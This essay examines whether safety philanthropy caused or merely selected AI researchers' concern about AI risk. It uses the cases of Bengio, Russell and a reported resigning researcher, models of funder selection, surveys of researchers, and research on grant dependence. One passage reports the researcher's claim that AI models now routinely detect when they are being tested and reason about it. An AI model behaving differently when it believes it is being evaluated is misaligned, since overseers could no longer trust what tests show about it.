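The idea that the 2017 grant caused the change of mind fits the order of events but not the gap of more than five and a half years. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a grant that changes someone's mind usually does so within three years, which leaves perhaps a 2% chance that the change comes in the half-year after ChatGPT. If the new systems caused the change, the chance might be 50%. The timing is then 25 times as probable if the new systems were the cause, so a critic who began 90% sure that the grant was responsible should end up about 74% confident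 that the new systems were.

Critics can still make a subtler case. In 2023 Bengio reasoned mainly from two claims, that human-level AI may arrive soon and that nobody knows how to control it. He based the first on his own expertise and could hardly have got it from a philanthropist. For the second he read more about AI safety, and much of that literature came from researchers whom safety philanthropies had funded, including Russell. ChatGPT might have alarmed him less if donors had not paid for the arguments he used to interpret it.

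This is plausible, so we can't be confident that Bengio would hold exactly his present view without safety philanthropy. But that is a much weaker claim than saying a grant to his laboratory changed his mind. His judgement that AI was advancing faster than expected adds a good deal of evidence to what safety researchers had already said, while his judgement about control adds less because he partly learned it from them.

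Bengio shared the 2018 Turing Award with Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun, whose views on AI risk offer a small comparison with his own. Hinton, who had worked for Google for a decade, also began to warn about AI in the spring of 2023. LeCun, who worked for Meta, saw the same systems and remained unworried. Hinton's change suggests that a scientist of Bengio's background could become alarmed without a safety grant. LeCun's reaction shows that ChatGPT alone was not enough to cause alarm, so something else about the three men must have mattered, such as how they thought the technology worked or how they felt about their employers.

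Three people are too few to settle this, and they knew one another. Bengio credits a May 2023 talk by Hinton with explaining that digital minds would soon surpass human ones because computers can share what they learn far faster than people can by talking. Hinton's and Bengio's views on that point are therefore not fully independent.

The later funding is easier to interpret because Bengio had already warned about AI in public by then. Open Philanthropy recommended another $2 million over two years for safety research at Mila, apparently in 2024. In 2025 Bengio founded LawZero, a nonprofit that works on safer designs for AI, with backing from Open Philanthropy, the Future of Life Institute, Jaan Tallinn and others. These funders seem to have chosen him for views he already held, but their support gives him a conflict of interest when he now discusses how much the world should spend on research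 like his.

### How reliable Bengio's account is

Much of this depends on Bengio's own explanation of why he changed his mind, and people often misjudge what has influenced them. A scientist would also rather credit the evidence than his funders. His essay does not mention the 2017 grant or the conference that supposedly changed his view that year.

As with Russell, Bengio may also remember the change as more clear-cut than it was. If he was already fairly worried in 2018, an account that places the whole change in 2023 would hide that and make the grant look less influential than it was. Going by Open Philanthropy's remark about "significant overlap", he may have been closer to its position in 2017 than his essay suggests, though a foundation explaining a grant has its own reasons to stress agreement.

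The 2016 interview confirms his account that he began as a sceptic, and the open letter confirms that he was ready to express alarm in public within four months of ChatGPT's release. He also makes unflattering admissions, such as having looked the other way about possible catastrophes, and warns that biases are probably still affecting his thinking. His memory of 2018 to 2022 most needs checking against lectures, interviews and emails from the time. If those showed him growing steadily more alarmed while the grant was running, slow conversion would become a much better explanation.

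It would also help to know whether the foundation renewed the grant. It planned to decide in 2020, but its page on the grant gives the criteria and not the decision. If the funding ended on schedule, Bengio changed his mind after it had stopped, which makes it hard to argue that the money changed it. If the foundation renewed the grant, he was still a grantee when ChatGPT appeared, and a critic could say that the money had taken longer than usual to influence him.

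### Jacob Coxon's reported scholarship

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon announced that he was leaving Anthropic. Huamani (2026) reported in *‘Gambling with our lives’* that Coxon had spent three years as a researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, and that he accused both companies of racing towards superintelligence that could improve itself. His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight.

A week later Ben Goertzel, who has worked for decades on building human-level AI, disputed the popular story. In *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*, Goertzel (2026) argued that Coxon was not an ordinary programmer frightened by his own work. In 2021 Coxon had been a fellow at Newspeak House, a London "college of political technology" that had reportedly received money from two effective altruist funds. In 2022, Goertzel wrote, Coxon received $20,159 from a Good Ventures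 scholarship programme for people interested in the long-term future. Good Ventures is the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna.

The scholarship is unconfirmed. Goertzel attributes the claim to the Capital Research Center, a conservative group that investigates nonprofits, and its reading of the foundation's filings. He calls the exact figure "online gossip" because records of individual recipients no longer seem to be public. American private foundations have to list their grants in tax returns that anyone may inspect, so the return for that year should show whether the payment was made. Coxon could also confirm or deny it.

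If Coxon did receive the reported scholarship, its timing is a better defence of his independence than its size. He resigned four years later, and in between he worked for companies that could pay him far more to keep quiet. The sum is small next to a salary at OpenAI or Anthropic, but that is a weak defence, because payments in the Medicare data were associated with higher prescribing even though the median payment was less than a hundredth of the scholarship.

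Goertzel's argument also weakens the claim that the money changed Coxon's mind. He portrays Coxon as a long-time believer in AI risk who joined the AI companies to change them from within, as the careers charity 80,000 Hours had long advised people to do. If Coxon was already a believer in 2021, the 2022 scholarship did not convert him, and the foundation was funding someone who agreed with it. If he was not, the scholarship might have converted him, but then he was hardly the long-time believer Goertzel describes. The Newspeak House fellowship doesn't show what he believed, because people go there to study politics and technology, and most could be interested in that without fearing extinction. A dated statement of Coxon's views from before 2022 would be better evidence than the tax return.

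Goertzel has a stronger case about what the resignation proves. If Coxon was already frightened when he joined, his fear is weaker evidence about what he found inside the leading companies, though many people took his resignation as a sign that what he saw there had frightened him. The objection applies less to his specific observations. He told Axios' *Scoop* that models now routinely detect when researchers are testing them and reason about it, and other people at the companies can confirm or deny that regardless of what he believed in 2021.

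Coxon also told Axios that he had left before any of his Anthropic equity vested. Employees had to stay six months, and he had been there four. Giving up that equity is some evidence that he was sincere, but it doesn't show where his concern originally came from. Coxon was answering a different suspicion, that employees of AI companies talk up the danger to make their products sound powerful and their shares valuable. His departure only partly answers it, because he still owns equity in OpenAI.

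If money influenced the resignation, it was more likely future income than a four-year-old scholarship. Coxon has said that he hopes to do work like that of the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit known for its forecasts of rapid AI progress, and safety donors fund such work. But he would then have been giving up equity for the chance of a smaller salary, which would be strange unless he was already worried about AI risk.

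## When funders choose people who are already concerned

If Coxon was already worried about AI when he received the reported scholarship, his is a case of selection, in which a funder picks someone who already agrees with it. In such cases the funding does not cause the person's concern. But selection can still give the public a badly distorted picture of what researchers think, because the people a funder picks differ from those it passes over.

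### An invented field of 1,000 researchers

Suppose a field has 1,000 AI researchers, and 100 of them are concerned about AI risk. A safety funder backs 60 of the concerned researchers. It also backs 6 of the other 900 because it finds their technical work useful.

| | Concerned | Not concerned | Share concerned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Funded | 60 | 6 | 91% |
| Unfunded | 40 | 894 | 4% |
| Whole field | 100 | 900 | 10% |

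Even though nobody has changed their mind, a journalist who interviews ten of the funded researchers will find that about nine are concerned, compared with about one in ten researchers picked at random from the whole field.

This table can't show whether the funder chose people who were already concerned or the grants changed their minds. A critic might conclude that grants change minds, since concern is about 21 times as common among the funded. The numbers would be the same if the funder had chosen 66 researchers at random, 3 of whom were already concerned, and the grants had then converted another 57. Dated statements could show which happened. If the funder selected people for their concern, all 60 concerned grantees held the view before the grant and many of them may have said so somewhere, whereas if the grants converted people, only 3 could have said so beforehand.

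### How selection can shift a whole field

Selection can also change what a field concludes, even if every scientist in it is honest. The philosophers Holman and Bruner (2017) argue this in *Experimentation by Industrial Selection*, using a case from medicine and a computer model.

The case concerns drugs that suppress an irregular heartbeat. Doctors hoped the drugs would prevent heart attacks, which are often preceded by an irregular heartbeat. Bernard Lown of Harvard, who proposed the idea, warned in 1979 that they might sometimes make the problem worse, and his group judged them by whether patients died, which took years and a great deal of money. Other researchers, including Joel Morganroth, measured only whether the heartbeat became regular, which took days or weeks.

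Drug companies funded researchers who used the quick method, and arranged for Morganroth to chair a conference on how regulators should evaluate the drugs. When one of their researchers found possible deadly side effects and began testing more rigorously, the companies cancelled his contracts. In 1989 a large randomised trial showed that the drugs made patients more likely to die. By then the drugs had killed tens of thousands of people, and perhaps hundreds of thousands.

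Holman and Bruner stress that Morganroth recommended the same methods before and after he worked with industry. Researchers like him could truthfully say that their views did not come from company money, because the companies paid them for views they already held.

The model reproduces this with scientists whose beliefs cannot respond to money at all:

1. Twenty scientists choose between two treatments. Treatment A, which stands for giving no drug, succeeds 50% of the time. Treatment B, the drug, succeeds 45% of the time. The scientists don't know these figures.
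2. In each round, every scientist runs between 50 and 100 trials of whichever treatment they think better. They then update their beliefs by Bayes's rule, using their own results and those of the colleagues they are in touch with.
3. The scientists use different methods, so they record different success rates for the same treatment. Scientist *i*'s rate for the drug comes from a normal distribution centred on 45%, with variance σ². A scientist with a lenient measure might honestly record 52%.
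4. A company funds every scientist whose method flatters the drug by more than a threshold T, that is, whose rate is above 0.45 + T. With T = 0.03, anyone who records more than 48% qualifies. Each funded scientist runs F extra trials per round.
5. In each round there is a 2% chance that one scientist leaves. The replacement arrives with random beliefs but copies the method of an existing scientist, and is more likely to copy a productive one:

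P(newcomer copies scientist *k*) = *k*'s trials per round ÷ everyone's trials per round

A funded scientist therefore produces more of the data that colleagues see and trains more of the next generation. Suppose 19 scientists remain after one leaves, and each runs 75 trials. Each has about a 5% chance of passing on their method. If the company pays one of them to run 100 extra trials, that scientist's chance rises to about 11%.

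In the simulations, even modest funding made the community less likely to settle on the better treatment, and more funding made it less likely still. The effect occurs only if scientists differ in method. If σ² is zero, everyone measures the drug the same way and the company has nobody to favour.

Holman and Bruner then added a public funder that supports the most productive scientists. This made matters worse, because the company's money had helped its favourites to qualify. The public funder did much better when it ignored any trials the company had paid for.

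Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto (2023), in *Epistemic diversity and industrial selection bias*, objected that no real company knows in advance how each scientist's method will perform. In their version of the model, the company has to learn this from results, but the company could still pull the community away from the truth. They also doubted that a public funder could tell which work industry had paid for, because disclosures are unreliable. In their simulations, a second funder that gave out money at random counteracted the bias.

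### Why Open Philanthropy chose Russell

Safety philanthropy selects people for their views, as its largest funder, Open Philanthropy, has said. Open Philanthropy backed Russell's Berkeley centre in 2016 partly because it knew of no comparably senior, mainstream academic who seemed as focused on reducing the risks of advanced AI, particularly "the specific risks we are most focused on". It also considered Russell an effective communicator with a good reputation throughout the field.

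The foundation's reasons support the defenders less than they might seem to. Every field has a most concerned senior academic, so a foundation that looks for one will always find one. Finding Russell therefore doesn't show how many of his peers agreed with him, and the foundation's wording suggests that in 2016 few of them were as focused on the problem as he was. The foundation also chose someone who was good at explaining his views, so the public was likely to hear more from him than from a typical professor.

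Not every choice was so clear-cut, as the vaguer "overlap" that the foundation found with Bengio shows.

The foundation also hoped the centre would attract other researchers. It expected that those curious about AI safety would find it easier to learn about, and that more of them would build careers in it. This resembles the last step of the model, in which well-funded scientists train the newcomers.

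### Where the model fits AI risk

Several of the model's assumptions also apply to AI research. AI researchers disagree about methods as well as conclusions. Some reason about how a very capable system would behave, some run experiments on existing systems, and others think only harm that has already happened is worth measuring. Funders can choose among these researchers, and those they fund can take on more students. Public money could compound the effect. If a government institute hires people with the longest publication records in AI safety, it will tend to hire those whom philanthropic funders paid to write the papers.

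Other assumptions don't carry over. Most importantly, Holman and Bruner assume that the company backs the worse treatment, whereas nobody knows whether safety philanthropy is backing the wrong side. If its grantees have the better methods, the same process would presumably move the field towards the truth. The model shows that selection can shift a consensus without corrupting anyone, but a critic who uses it against AI researchers still has to show that the shift was a mistake.

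Unlike the scientists in the model, those who study human extinction can't count successes and failures. No trial will show them who was right the way the 1989 trial did for heart drugs, so an error produced by selection could last much longer in this field.

A funder's influence also depends on the size of the field. The model has 20 scientists, whereas *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) found 165,226 people named as authors on AI papers posted online over about four years. A philanthropy can easily shape a small specialty such as AI safety, but it would struggle to shape a field that large. AI companies also select people, mostly hiring those willing to build more powerful systems.

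### Counting experts and listening to one

Selection most weakens arguments that count experts. Suppose that in the invented field 300 researchers would be concerned if AI were really dangerous, and 100 if it were not. The funder can find 60 concerned researchers either way. The statement "60 funded experts are concerned" is equally probable whether or not the danger is real, so it fails Goldman's condition and adds no evidence. A random sample of 66 researchers would be informative, because it would contain about 20 concerned people if the danger were real and about 7 if it were not.

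One person's testimony is different if the listener had a reason to consult that person other than their concern. Anyone wondering in 2014 what leading AI researchers thought might have asked Stuart Russell, because he co-wrote the standard textbook. His answer was equally good evidence whether or not a foundation later liked it. When an unknown researcher became prominent through a funder, their concern is little evidence, since the funder was bound to find somebody who was worried. Their experiments and arguments still count as much as anyone else's.

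Expert counts are still popular as evidence. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports its claim of a broad consensus partly by noting that "hundreds of luminaries" signed the 2023 statement on extinction. Even 1,000 signatures, all from people who had published on AI, would be only 0.6% of the authors O’Donovan and colleagues found. Most of the other 99.4% probably never had the chance to sign, so the number of signatures can't show what share of the field agrees or disagrees.

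The same is true of *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), apparently the employees' letter that Wang tried to link to FTX. It lists 1,171 signatories from leading AI companies, but not how many people saw it and declined to sign. Safety philanthropy is unlikely to have selected the signatories through its grants, since AI companies pay their salaries, but they chose to sign and so aren't a representative sample. The letter's best evidence is the opinions of senior signatories, including the chief scientist of OpenAI and a co-founder of Anthropic, whose views on whether AI research is close to automating itself would be worth having even if nobody else had signed.

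### What surveys of AI researchers found

Learning what the field thinks requires asking researchers whom no funder chose. Two large surveys were meant to do this, and their results seem at first to disagree.

O'Donovan and colleagues at University College London ran the newer survey in the summer of 2024. They wrote to a random selection of published AI researchers and asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Only 3% of the answers named existential risk. Malicious use came first with 11%, followed by misuse, misinformation and lost jobs. Asked to weigh AI's benefits against its risks, 87% said the benefits were greater or the two were about equal, and 9% said the risks were greater.

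The 3% is slightly too low as a measure of concern about AI risk, because the team counted worries about alignment and human loss of control separately, at 4%. Some of those answers were about AI making important decisions badly, so the figure for AI risk concern is between 3% and 7%.

The well-known claim that researchers see a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity comes from the older survey. The research group AI Impacts ran it in 2023 among people who had published at six leading venues. The group's *FAQ* gives the details and defends the methods.

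| | O’Donovan and colleagues | AI Impacts |
|---|---|---|
| Date of survey | 2024 | 2023 |
| Researchers invited | 99,516 | About 20,000 |
| Started the survey | 7.6% | 15% |
| Reached the end | 5.3% | 14% |
| Payment | None | $50 |
| Question | Greatest single worry | Probability of extinction or similar |
| Result | 3% named existential risk | Median of 5% or 10%, depending on wording |

AI Impacts gives the London team's rival survey a response rate of 4%, counting only the 4,260 responses the team analysed, but its own 15% counts everyone who answered anything. The fairer comparison is with 7.6% for the London survey, and AI Impacts' rate is still higher.

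About half of the researchers in the 2023 survey put the risk of AI ending humanity at 5% or more, but very few in the 2024 survey considered it the main problem. These results are compatible, because a researcher may think the risk is 5% and still worry more about misinformation, which is already here. A newspaper reader who had heard mostly from funded safety researchers would probably estimate the first share fairly well but greatly overestimate the second.

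Opinion may have changed since then. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a new survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned wanted to slow or stop development of the most advanced systems. But people may want a slowdown because they fear for jobs or elections, so this result doesn't directly measure concern about extinction.

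### How much the wording matters

AI Impacts asked each researcher one of three versions of its main question, chosen at random. The median answer was 5% for the chance that future AI would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, 5% for the chance of this happening within 100 years, and 10% for the chance of it happening because humans couldn't control AI.

These answers are inconsistent. Losing control of AI is only one way AI might cause extinction, so it can't be more likely than all the ways combined. Mentioning a cause seems to have doubled the estimate, perhaps because it helped people imagine the event.

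An advocate and a sceptic could also quote the survey accurately and leave quite different impressions, depending on which statistic they chose. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a mean of 16.2% for the first version, more than three times the median. A minority of researchers gave very high numbers, which raised the mean. *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) puts the share who saw at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as extinction at between 37.8% and 51.4%.

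A 2023 experiment by Karger and colleagues found a still larger effect. They told people the odds of some rare events, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of dying by lightning, then asked for the chance of extinction in the form "1 in X". The answers were nearly a million times lower than those from the usual question. AI Impacts replies that the result is surprising and that, as far as it knows, nobody has repeated it. It also argues that someone who really meant 0.0001% would round to 0% or 1%, not 5%. That reply is reasonable, but the experiment is still a good reason to treat the 5% as a sign that researchers take the possibility seriously, not as a forecast.

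### Who answers, and who pays

A survey can suffer from selection too, because people decide whether to reply. In the extreme case where everyone who ignored the AI Impacts survey thought the risk was negligible, only about 7% of those invited would have put it at 5% or more.

The real figure is probably much nearer to half. The invitation described the topic as the future of AI progress and didn't mention risk, and 95% of those who answered any question reached the end. AI Impacts also looked separately at respondents who had given little or no thought to the effects of smarter-than-human machines. Their median was 5% as well. Such people are unlikely to have replied out of alarm, and few of them can owe their opinion to a safety grant. (Their estimates are also not worth much as evidence about AI, for the same reason.)

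Some researchers refused to take the survey because of their views. Tom Dietterich, one of the professors whom GiveWell had interviewed in 2014, told Scientific American (*AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*) that he read the questions and declined. He thought many of them were written from the "AI-doomer" perspective, and some required respondents to assume that machines would eventually outperform humans at every task. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took the survey and regretted it.

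AI Impacts guesses from a very small poll that such objections might be why 10% of the nonrespondents didn't reply. If everyone in that 10% put the risk below 5%, and the other nonrespondents resembled the people who replied, the share putting the risk at 5% or above would fall from 50% to about 46%.

Self-selection can have a much larger effect than this when the topic is obvious. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* asked the audience of an event on AI risk at Harvard almost the same question. Before the event, the median answer was between 40% and 60%. Some of the gap between the two surveys may come from the two years separating them and from small changes to the question, but most of it is probably due to who chooses to attend such an event.

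The other objection is that safety philanthropy helped pay for the 2023 survey. Scientific American reported that AI Impacts had received money from Open Philanthropy and Effective Altruism Funds, and that some researchers thought this might have influenced the questions. O'Donovan and colleagues also object that the survey came from an organisation focused on existential risk, and that asking for probabilities kept respondents from describing the problem in their own way.

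Katja Grace, who leads the survey, told Scientific American that she had written one of the best pieces on the case against expecting AI to wipe out humanity. AI Impacts adds that such work has been easy to fund, so it had little reason to please anyone. It also points out that much of the money went to respondents. It would be odd to spend about $100,000 to make the sample less biased and then bias the survey for the donors.

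The point about payments is convincing. The claim that funding was easy to find is less so, because funding is easiest to find for people who already want to study what the funder cares about. The donors did not need to influence the answers if they could choose a team that would ask about extinction. The London team also had views of its own, and presents its 3% as a corrective to the focus on speculative risks. An open question about a person's greatest worry was likely to produce a low percentage for any single danger.

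Repeated surveys offer a better check than people's accounts of their own motives. When AI Impacts first ran its survey in 2016, the year Open Philanthropy made AI a priority, the median researcher gave a 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction. In 2023, after years of rapidly growing grants, the median was still 5%. If the grants had been persuading AI researchers in general, it should have risen. But it didn't rise after ChatGPT either, so the median may be too crude a measure to show changes of mind. Many researchers may say "5%" just to mean "unlikely but possible".

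## When money spreads or sustains a view

Much of the philanthropic money for AI safety has gone to people who were already worried about AI. A grant to such a person can pay for more work, bring the work to more people, or keep the person holding or voicing a concern they would otherwise have dropped.

When funding lets researchers do more work or reach a larger audience, it spreads an opinion they already held, so it doesn't affect whether their concern is independent. Funding that sustains a concern does matter for independence, but only for what the person says afterward. If a grant in 2016 kept someone worried until 2024, it still had no influence on what they wrote in 2014.

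### What Russell's grants paid for

Stuart Russell needed substantial new money to start a centre at Berkeley. He had committed most of his other funding or soon would, and Open Philanthropy knew of nobody else who might give the centre a large sum in the near future. Russell's concern about AI risk did not come from the 2016 grant, but without that money the Center for Human-Compatible AI would probably not have been founded, or at least not as early.

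Russell estimated that a fully funded centre could spend up to $2 million in its first year and later about $7 million a year. The foundation gave about $1.1 million a year, partly so that researchers who already worked on AI safety could spend more time on it and do better work.

More grants followed. The table combines the foundation's pages with Longterm Wiki's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative — CHAI Internships*, an online copy of one of the foundation's grant records.

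| When | Amount | What it paid for |
|---|---|---|
| August 2016 | $5,555,550 over five years | Launching the centre |
| After January 2019 | $705,000 over two years | Machine learning researchers at a partner nonprofit, and support for the centre |
| November 2019 | $200,000 over two years | Research by graduate students and postdocs |
| November 2019 or later | $17,000 | Publicity for Russell's book *Human Compatible* |
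| January 2021 | $11,955,246 over five years | More research and student training |
| After February 2022 | $1,050,000 over two years | Stipends, software and computing for interns |

Only the $17,000 grant paid directly for a larger audience. Open Philanthropy gave it to a publicity firm, Press Shop, after Russell had finished the book, so it can't have changed what he wrote. It was less than 0.1% of the roughly $19.5 million in the table. The other grants probably did more to enlarge Russell's audience in the long run, because a journalist looking for an expert on AI risk will find him more easily as the director of a Berkeley centre than as a concerned professor.

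The same grant can affect two people differently. Russell was concerned about AI risk before the centre existed, but an intern might arrive only curious and leave worried. The stipend could then be a cause of the intern's concern.

### Helping people who already agree

Political scientists have long puzzled over a similar pattern in Washington, where lobbyists spend most of their time with legislators who already agree with them. This seems a waste if they want to change votes. There is also no good evidence that donations buy votes. One analysis implied that farm groups had won votes on a 1985 farm bill by raising their contributions by only $180, which seems too little to have changed how legislators voted.

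Hall and Deardorff (2006), in *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy*, proposed that lobbyists mostly help legislators who already share their goals, rather than trying to change anyone's mind. Legislators care about more issues than they have the time and staff to work on. A lobbyist who specialises in one of those issues can supply research, draft amendments and news of what other members are planning. The legislator then does more on that issue for their own reasons, though an outsider might think they were working for the lobby.

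In the model, legislators divide a limited budget of effort between the lobbyist's issue and everything else. Lobbying enlarges the budget without changing their preferences. The same reasoning applies to a professor. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a professor has $1 million a year and always chooses to spend 30% of it on AI safety. If a donor adds another $1 million with no conditions, safety spending rises by $300,000 and the other $700,000 goes to the professor's other interests. A professor who preferred to spend 80% on safety would have added $800,000. A donor who cares only about safety should therefore give to whoever already cares about it most.

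The donor could also match every dollar the professor spends on safety. If the professor spends the usual $300,000, the donor adds $300,000, and safety spending rises by as much as it did with the $1 million gift, for less than a third of the price. Hall and Deardorff think lobbying usually resembles a matching grant, because a legislator has to put in staff time to use the help.

Their theory predicts that lobbyists will favour their strongest and most productive allies and seldom approach people who are undecided. Open Philanthropy's support for Russell fits this prediction well. Its grant to Yoshua Bengio's group fits less well, because the foundation also hoped to interest talented students who had not yet taken up the subject.

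Hall and Deardorff agree with earlier scholars that lobbyists act mainly as extra staff for allied legislators, but think those scholars were wrong to infer that lobbyists have little influence. A critic of safety philanthropy could similarly accept that Russell's views are his own and still object that a few donors can decide which professors get a centre. That complaint about donors' power is reasonable, but it differs from the claim that money produced his concern.

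### When a laboratory depends on a grant

A laboratory that hires people on a grant may come to depend on it. In *Science, Interrupted*, Tham (2020) studied laboratories whose grants from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) were renewed later than planned. In the two years around a delay, they cut their spending by more than 20% in an average month and by more than 90% at the lowest point. Most of the cut was in pay to employees, and laboratories with other grants cut less.

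Tham measured spending, so the results show that money sustains work but not whether it sustains belief. They do suggest that pressure on tenured professors might come from concern for their postdocs, who may lose their salaries if a grant ends even though the professors will keep theirs. A professor who wants to protect their postdocs has a reason to avoid annoying the funder.

That reason is stronger if one funder provides most of the money. The EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruists, lists the philanthropic funding for safety that Russell's centre had received by June 2022: more than $17.1 million from Open Philanthropy, just under $780,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, and a little over $120,000 from Effective Altruism Funds. Open Philanthropy's share was about 95%, though the list leaves out money from governments and universities. Open Philanthropy also renewed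 its support seven months before its first five-year grant was due to end, so there was no break in its funding that would have shown what Russell would say without it.

### The renewal terms of Bengio's grant

The conditions for renewing a grant can show what a funder wants from its grantees. Open Philanthropy's *Montreal Institute for Learning Algorithms — AI Safety Research* (2017) sets them out for Bengio's group. In 2020, the foundation would probably renew the grant if its advisers and others in the field thought the research was going well, and if the foundation and Bengio had reached "a better mutual understanding" of how his research was likely to be valuable. It would probably not renew if he was using "half or more of our funding" for directions it did not find particularly promising.

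Bengio and his co-investigators at the University of Montreal received $400,000 a year, so they could have spent nearly $200,000 of it on work the foundation thought unpromising and still hoped for renewal. The terms did not mention public statements or beliefs about catastrophe, so Bengio could have worked on approved projects for four years while telling interviewers that AI posed no threat. Read literally, the half-or-more clause put pressure only on his choice of research, and most funders apply some pressure of that kind.

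The condition about mutual understanding is vaguer. It could have meant that the foundation would come to accept Bengio's plans, since its advisers had reservations about parts of them. But the foundation controlled the money, and an anxious grantee might have read the condition as a request to agree. The foundation also considered advanced AI dangerous. If Bengio had decided by 2020 that the danger was imaginary, he would have struggled to propose safety research that either he or the foundation found promising.

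So the terms could have influenced his beliefs indirectly, but probably not much, because his institute was already fairly well funded. The same terms would put much more pressure on a young researcher with no other grant.

It is unclear whether the foundation renewed the grant in 2020. Open Philanthropy's list of grants under the institute's old name has only one other entry, for $237,931, which the foundation's *Mila — Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* dates to November 2021. But the list omits a larger grant per year than the 2017 award, the $2 million over two years that the foundation gave the institute under its new name, apparently in 2024. Because the list is incomplete, it can't show how much of the foundation's money Bengio's group was still receiving when he became much more alarmed in 2023.

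### What it costs to change a scientist's topic

If grants mainly influence which topics scientists study, it matters how easily money can move them from one topic to another. Myers (2020), in *The Elasticity of Science*, estimated this from NIH records. The NIH runs open competitions in which scientists propose work of their own choosing, but it also issues calls for research on particular subjects and sets money aside for them. Myers paired each call with roughly 140,000 scientists who might have applied, which gave about 20 million pairs, and checked who did. On average, a scientist had about a 1 in 1,800 chance of applying to a given call.

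To measure how close each call was to a scientist's earlier work, Myers used software that compares texts and gives the most weight to rare terms that both use often. The estimate then depends on how scientists trade closeness against money:

change of direction per extra dollar = (effect of a dollar on the chance of applying) ÷ (effect of a unit of similarity on the chance of applying)

Similarity had much more influence than money. The American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020) reports that being in the top percentile of similarity had about 100 times the effect of being at the 80th percentile. According to an abstract of the 2018 working paper, reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), moving a scientist by one standard deviation took four times the usual funding, or an extra $1 million a year.

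One standard deviation is a modest move. In an example from Myers, it is roughly the difference between testing a dengue vaccine in monkeys and testing a vaccine against a monkey relative of HIV.

Awards in one of Myers's samples averaged about $400,000 in the first year, almost exactly what Bengio's group received annually. If it took as much money to redirect AI researchers as biomedical scientists, a grant of that size would have changed their direction very little. AI researchers are probably easier to redirect, because a biomedical laboratory may need new machines that cost over $100,000 each, while a computer scientist can often start on a new problem with the same computers. NIH staff also told Myers that they use calls for grant applications to fill gaps in their portfolio. If scientists had avoided those subjects because they disliked them, getting them to switch would cost more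 than an ordinary change of topic.

Changes of topic may not last either. According to ACSH, an American science advocacy group that summarised the working paper, many researchers returned to their main interests when the targeted award ended. *Evolution of funding for collaborative health research towards higher-level patient-oriented research* (2023) compared European and American programmes and found that funders' strategies clearly changed which projects received money but had a more moderate effect on what scientists published. This may be partly because scientists can describe much the same work in whatever terms a funder prefers.

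These findings suggest that a long career in AI safety is weak evidence of lasting concern. Someone who has spent ten years learning the field would find it hard to start again elsewhere, even if they had stopped worrying and their funder did not mind. The findings don't show how easily money can change what people say, because learning a new topic takes months of reading, while adding a sentence about catastrophe to a lecture, or leaving out a doubt, takes almost no effort.

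### Cremer and Kemp's account of fear

In 2021 Carla Zoe Cremer of the Future of Humanity Institute and Luke Kemp of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk published *Democratising Risk*. The paper argued that existential risk research lacked a rigorous and safe method. Cremer wrote publicly about how hard it had been to produce. It was in its 28th version, and more than 20 people had reviewed it, about half of whom Cremer and Kemp had sought out because they expected scepticism.

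Some reviewers, often senior scholars, privately told Cremer and Kemp that criticising central figures in effective altruism would make it impossible to get money from funders such as Open Philanthropy. According to Cremer, some of these reviewers then tried to stop the paper from being published, largely because they feared it would offend those funders. Other people privately thanked Cremer and Kemp and said they would not have dared to write it. Cremer and Kemp did not know whether the fears were justified.

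William MacAskill, a co-founder of the movement, replied that he was sorry they had had to worry about funding and would be excited to fund more in-depth criticism. Another commenter, who was about to start work at Open Philanthropy, pointed out that the foundation had steadily funded Cremer's institute, which had dozens of researchers, and found it inconceivable that the foundation would stop because of one paper. Kemp's centre did not appear in the foundation's grants database, so it had no such grant to lose. The commenter had spent three years at another of the movement's organisations and had looked for a documented case of a funder punishing criticism, but had never found one.

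A future employee is not a neutral witness, but Cremer largely agreed. She also hadn't seen enough evidence to justify the fear, and her own dealings with the foundation's staff suggested the opposite. She was more concerned about people lower down, who had some influence over junior researchers' funding and jobs and acted as if the foundation would retaliate. If she is right, grantees could keep quiet even when a funder welcomes criticism, without the funder knowing.

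People who believe such fear is common say examples are scarce because frightened researchers don't publish. That may be true, but it makes their claim hard to test, because examples would also be scarce if hardly anyone were afraid. Cremer and Kemp's case is ambiguous because they report pressure but still published the paper.

Their paper also criticised a school of thought and its methods rather than claiming that AI is safe, so the episode gives only indirect evidence of what would happen to a grantee who made that claim. Both the FTX Future Fund and Open Philanthropy later offered prizes for sceptical essays about AI risk, which counts against the idea that funders wanted to silence doubters. But a one-off prize does little to reassure a grantee who depends on having their grant renewed.

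Fear of losing a grant makes continued expressions of concern less informative, even if it changes nobody's beliefs. Suppose an onlooker thinks there is a 70% chance that a researcher who was worried in 2018 still is. If only 10% of people who had stopped worrying would still express concern, then hearing the researcher express it should make the onlooker 96% confident that the concern is real. If this fear raises that 10% to 60%, the onlooker should be only 80% confident. The fear doesn't make the researcher's 2018 statement less informative, unless it was already affecting what researchers said then.

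### People who leave unnoticed

Many people who stop worrying about AI risk probably don't pretend to still be worried. They take a job in another field, and few publish an essay about a danger that no longer concerns them. A foundation's grants database doesn't record which grantees later changed their minds. Most alumni of the MATS training programme work in AI safety, but that doesn't show why the others do something else.

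Unnoticed departures make the people who remain look steadier than the original group was. Suppose that 100 funded researchers were worried in 2018, and that 30 of them had stopped worrying by 2023:

| | Still worried | No longer worried |
|---|---|---|
| Stayed in the field | 60 | 10 |
| Left | 10 | 20 |

In this invented case, 70% of the original group are still worried, compared with 86% of those who stayed in the field. If six of the ten who stayed without believing still express concern to protect their grants, 94% of those still in the field will express concern. Departures account for 16 points of the gap between 70% and 94%, and statements made to protect grants account for the other 8. A critic who sees that almost no funded researcher recants, and blames the grants, would therefore be mostly wrong.

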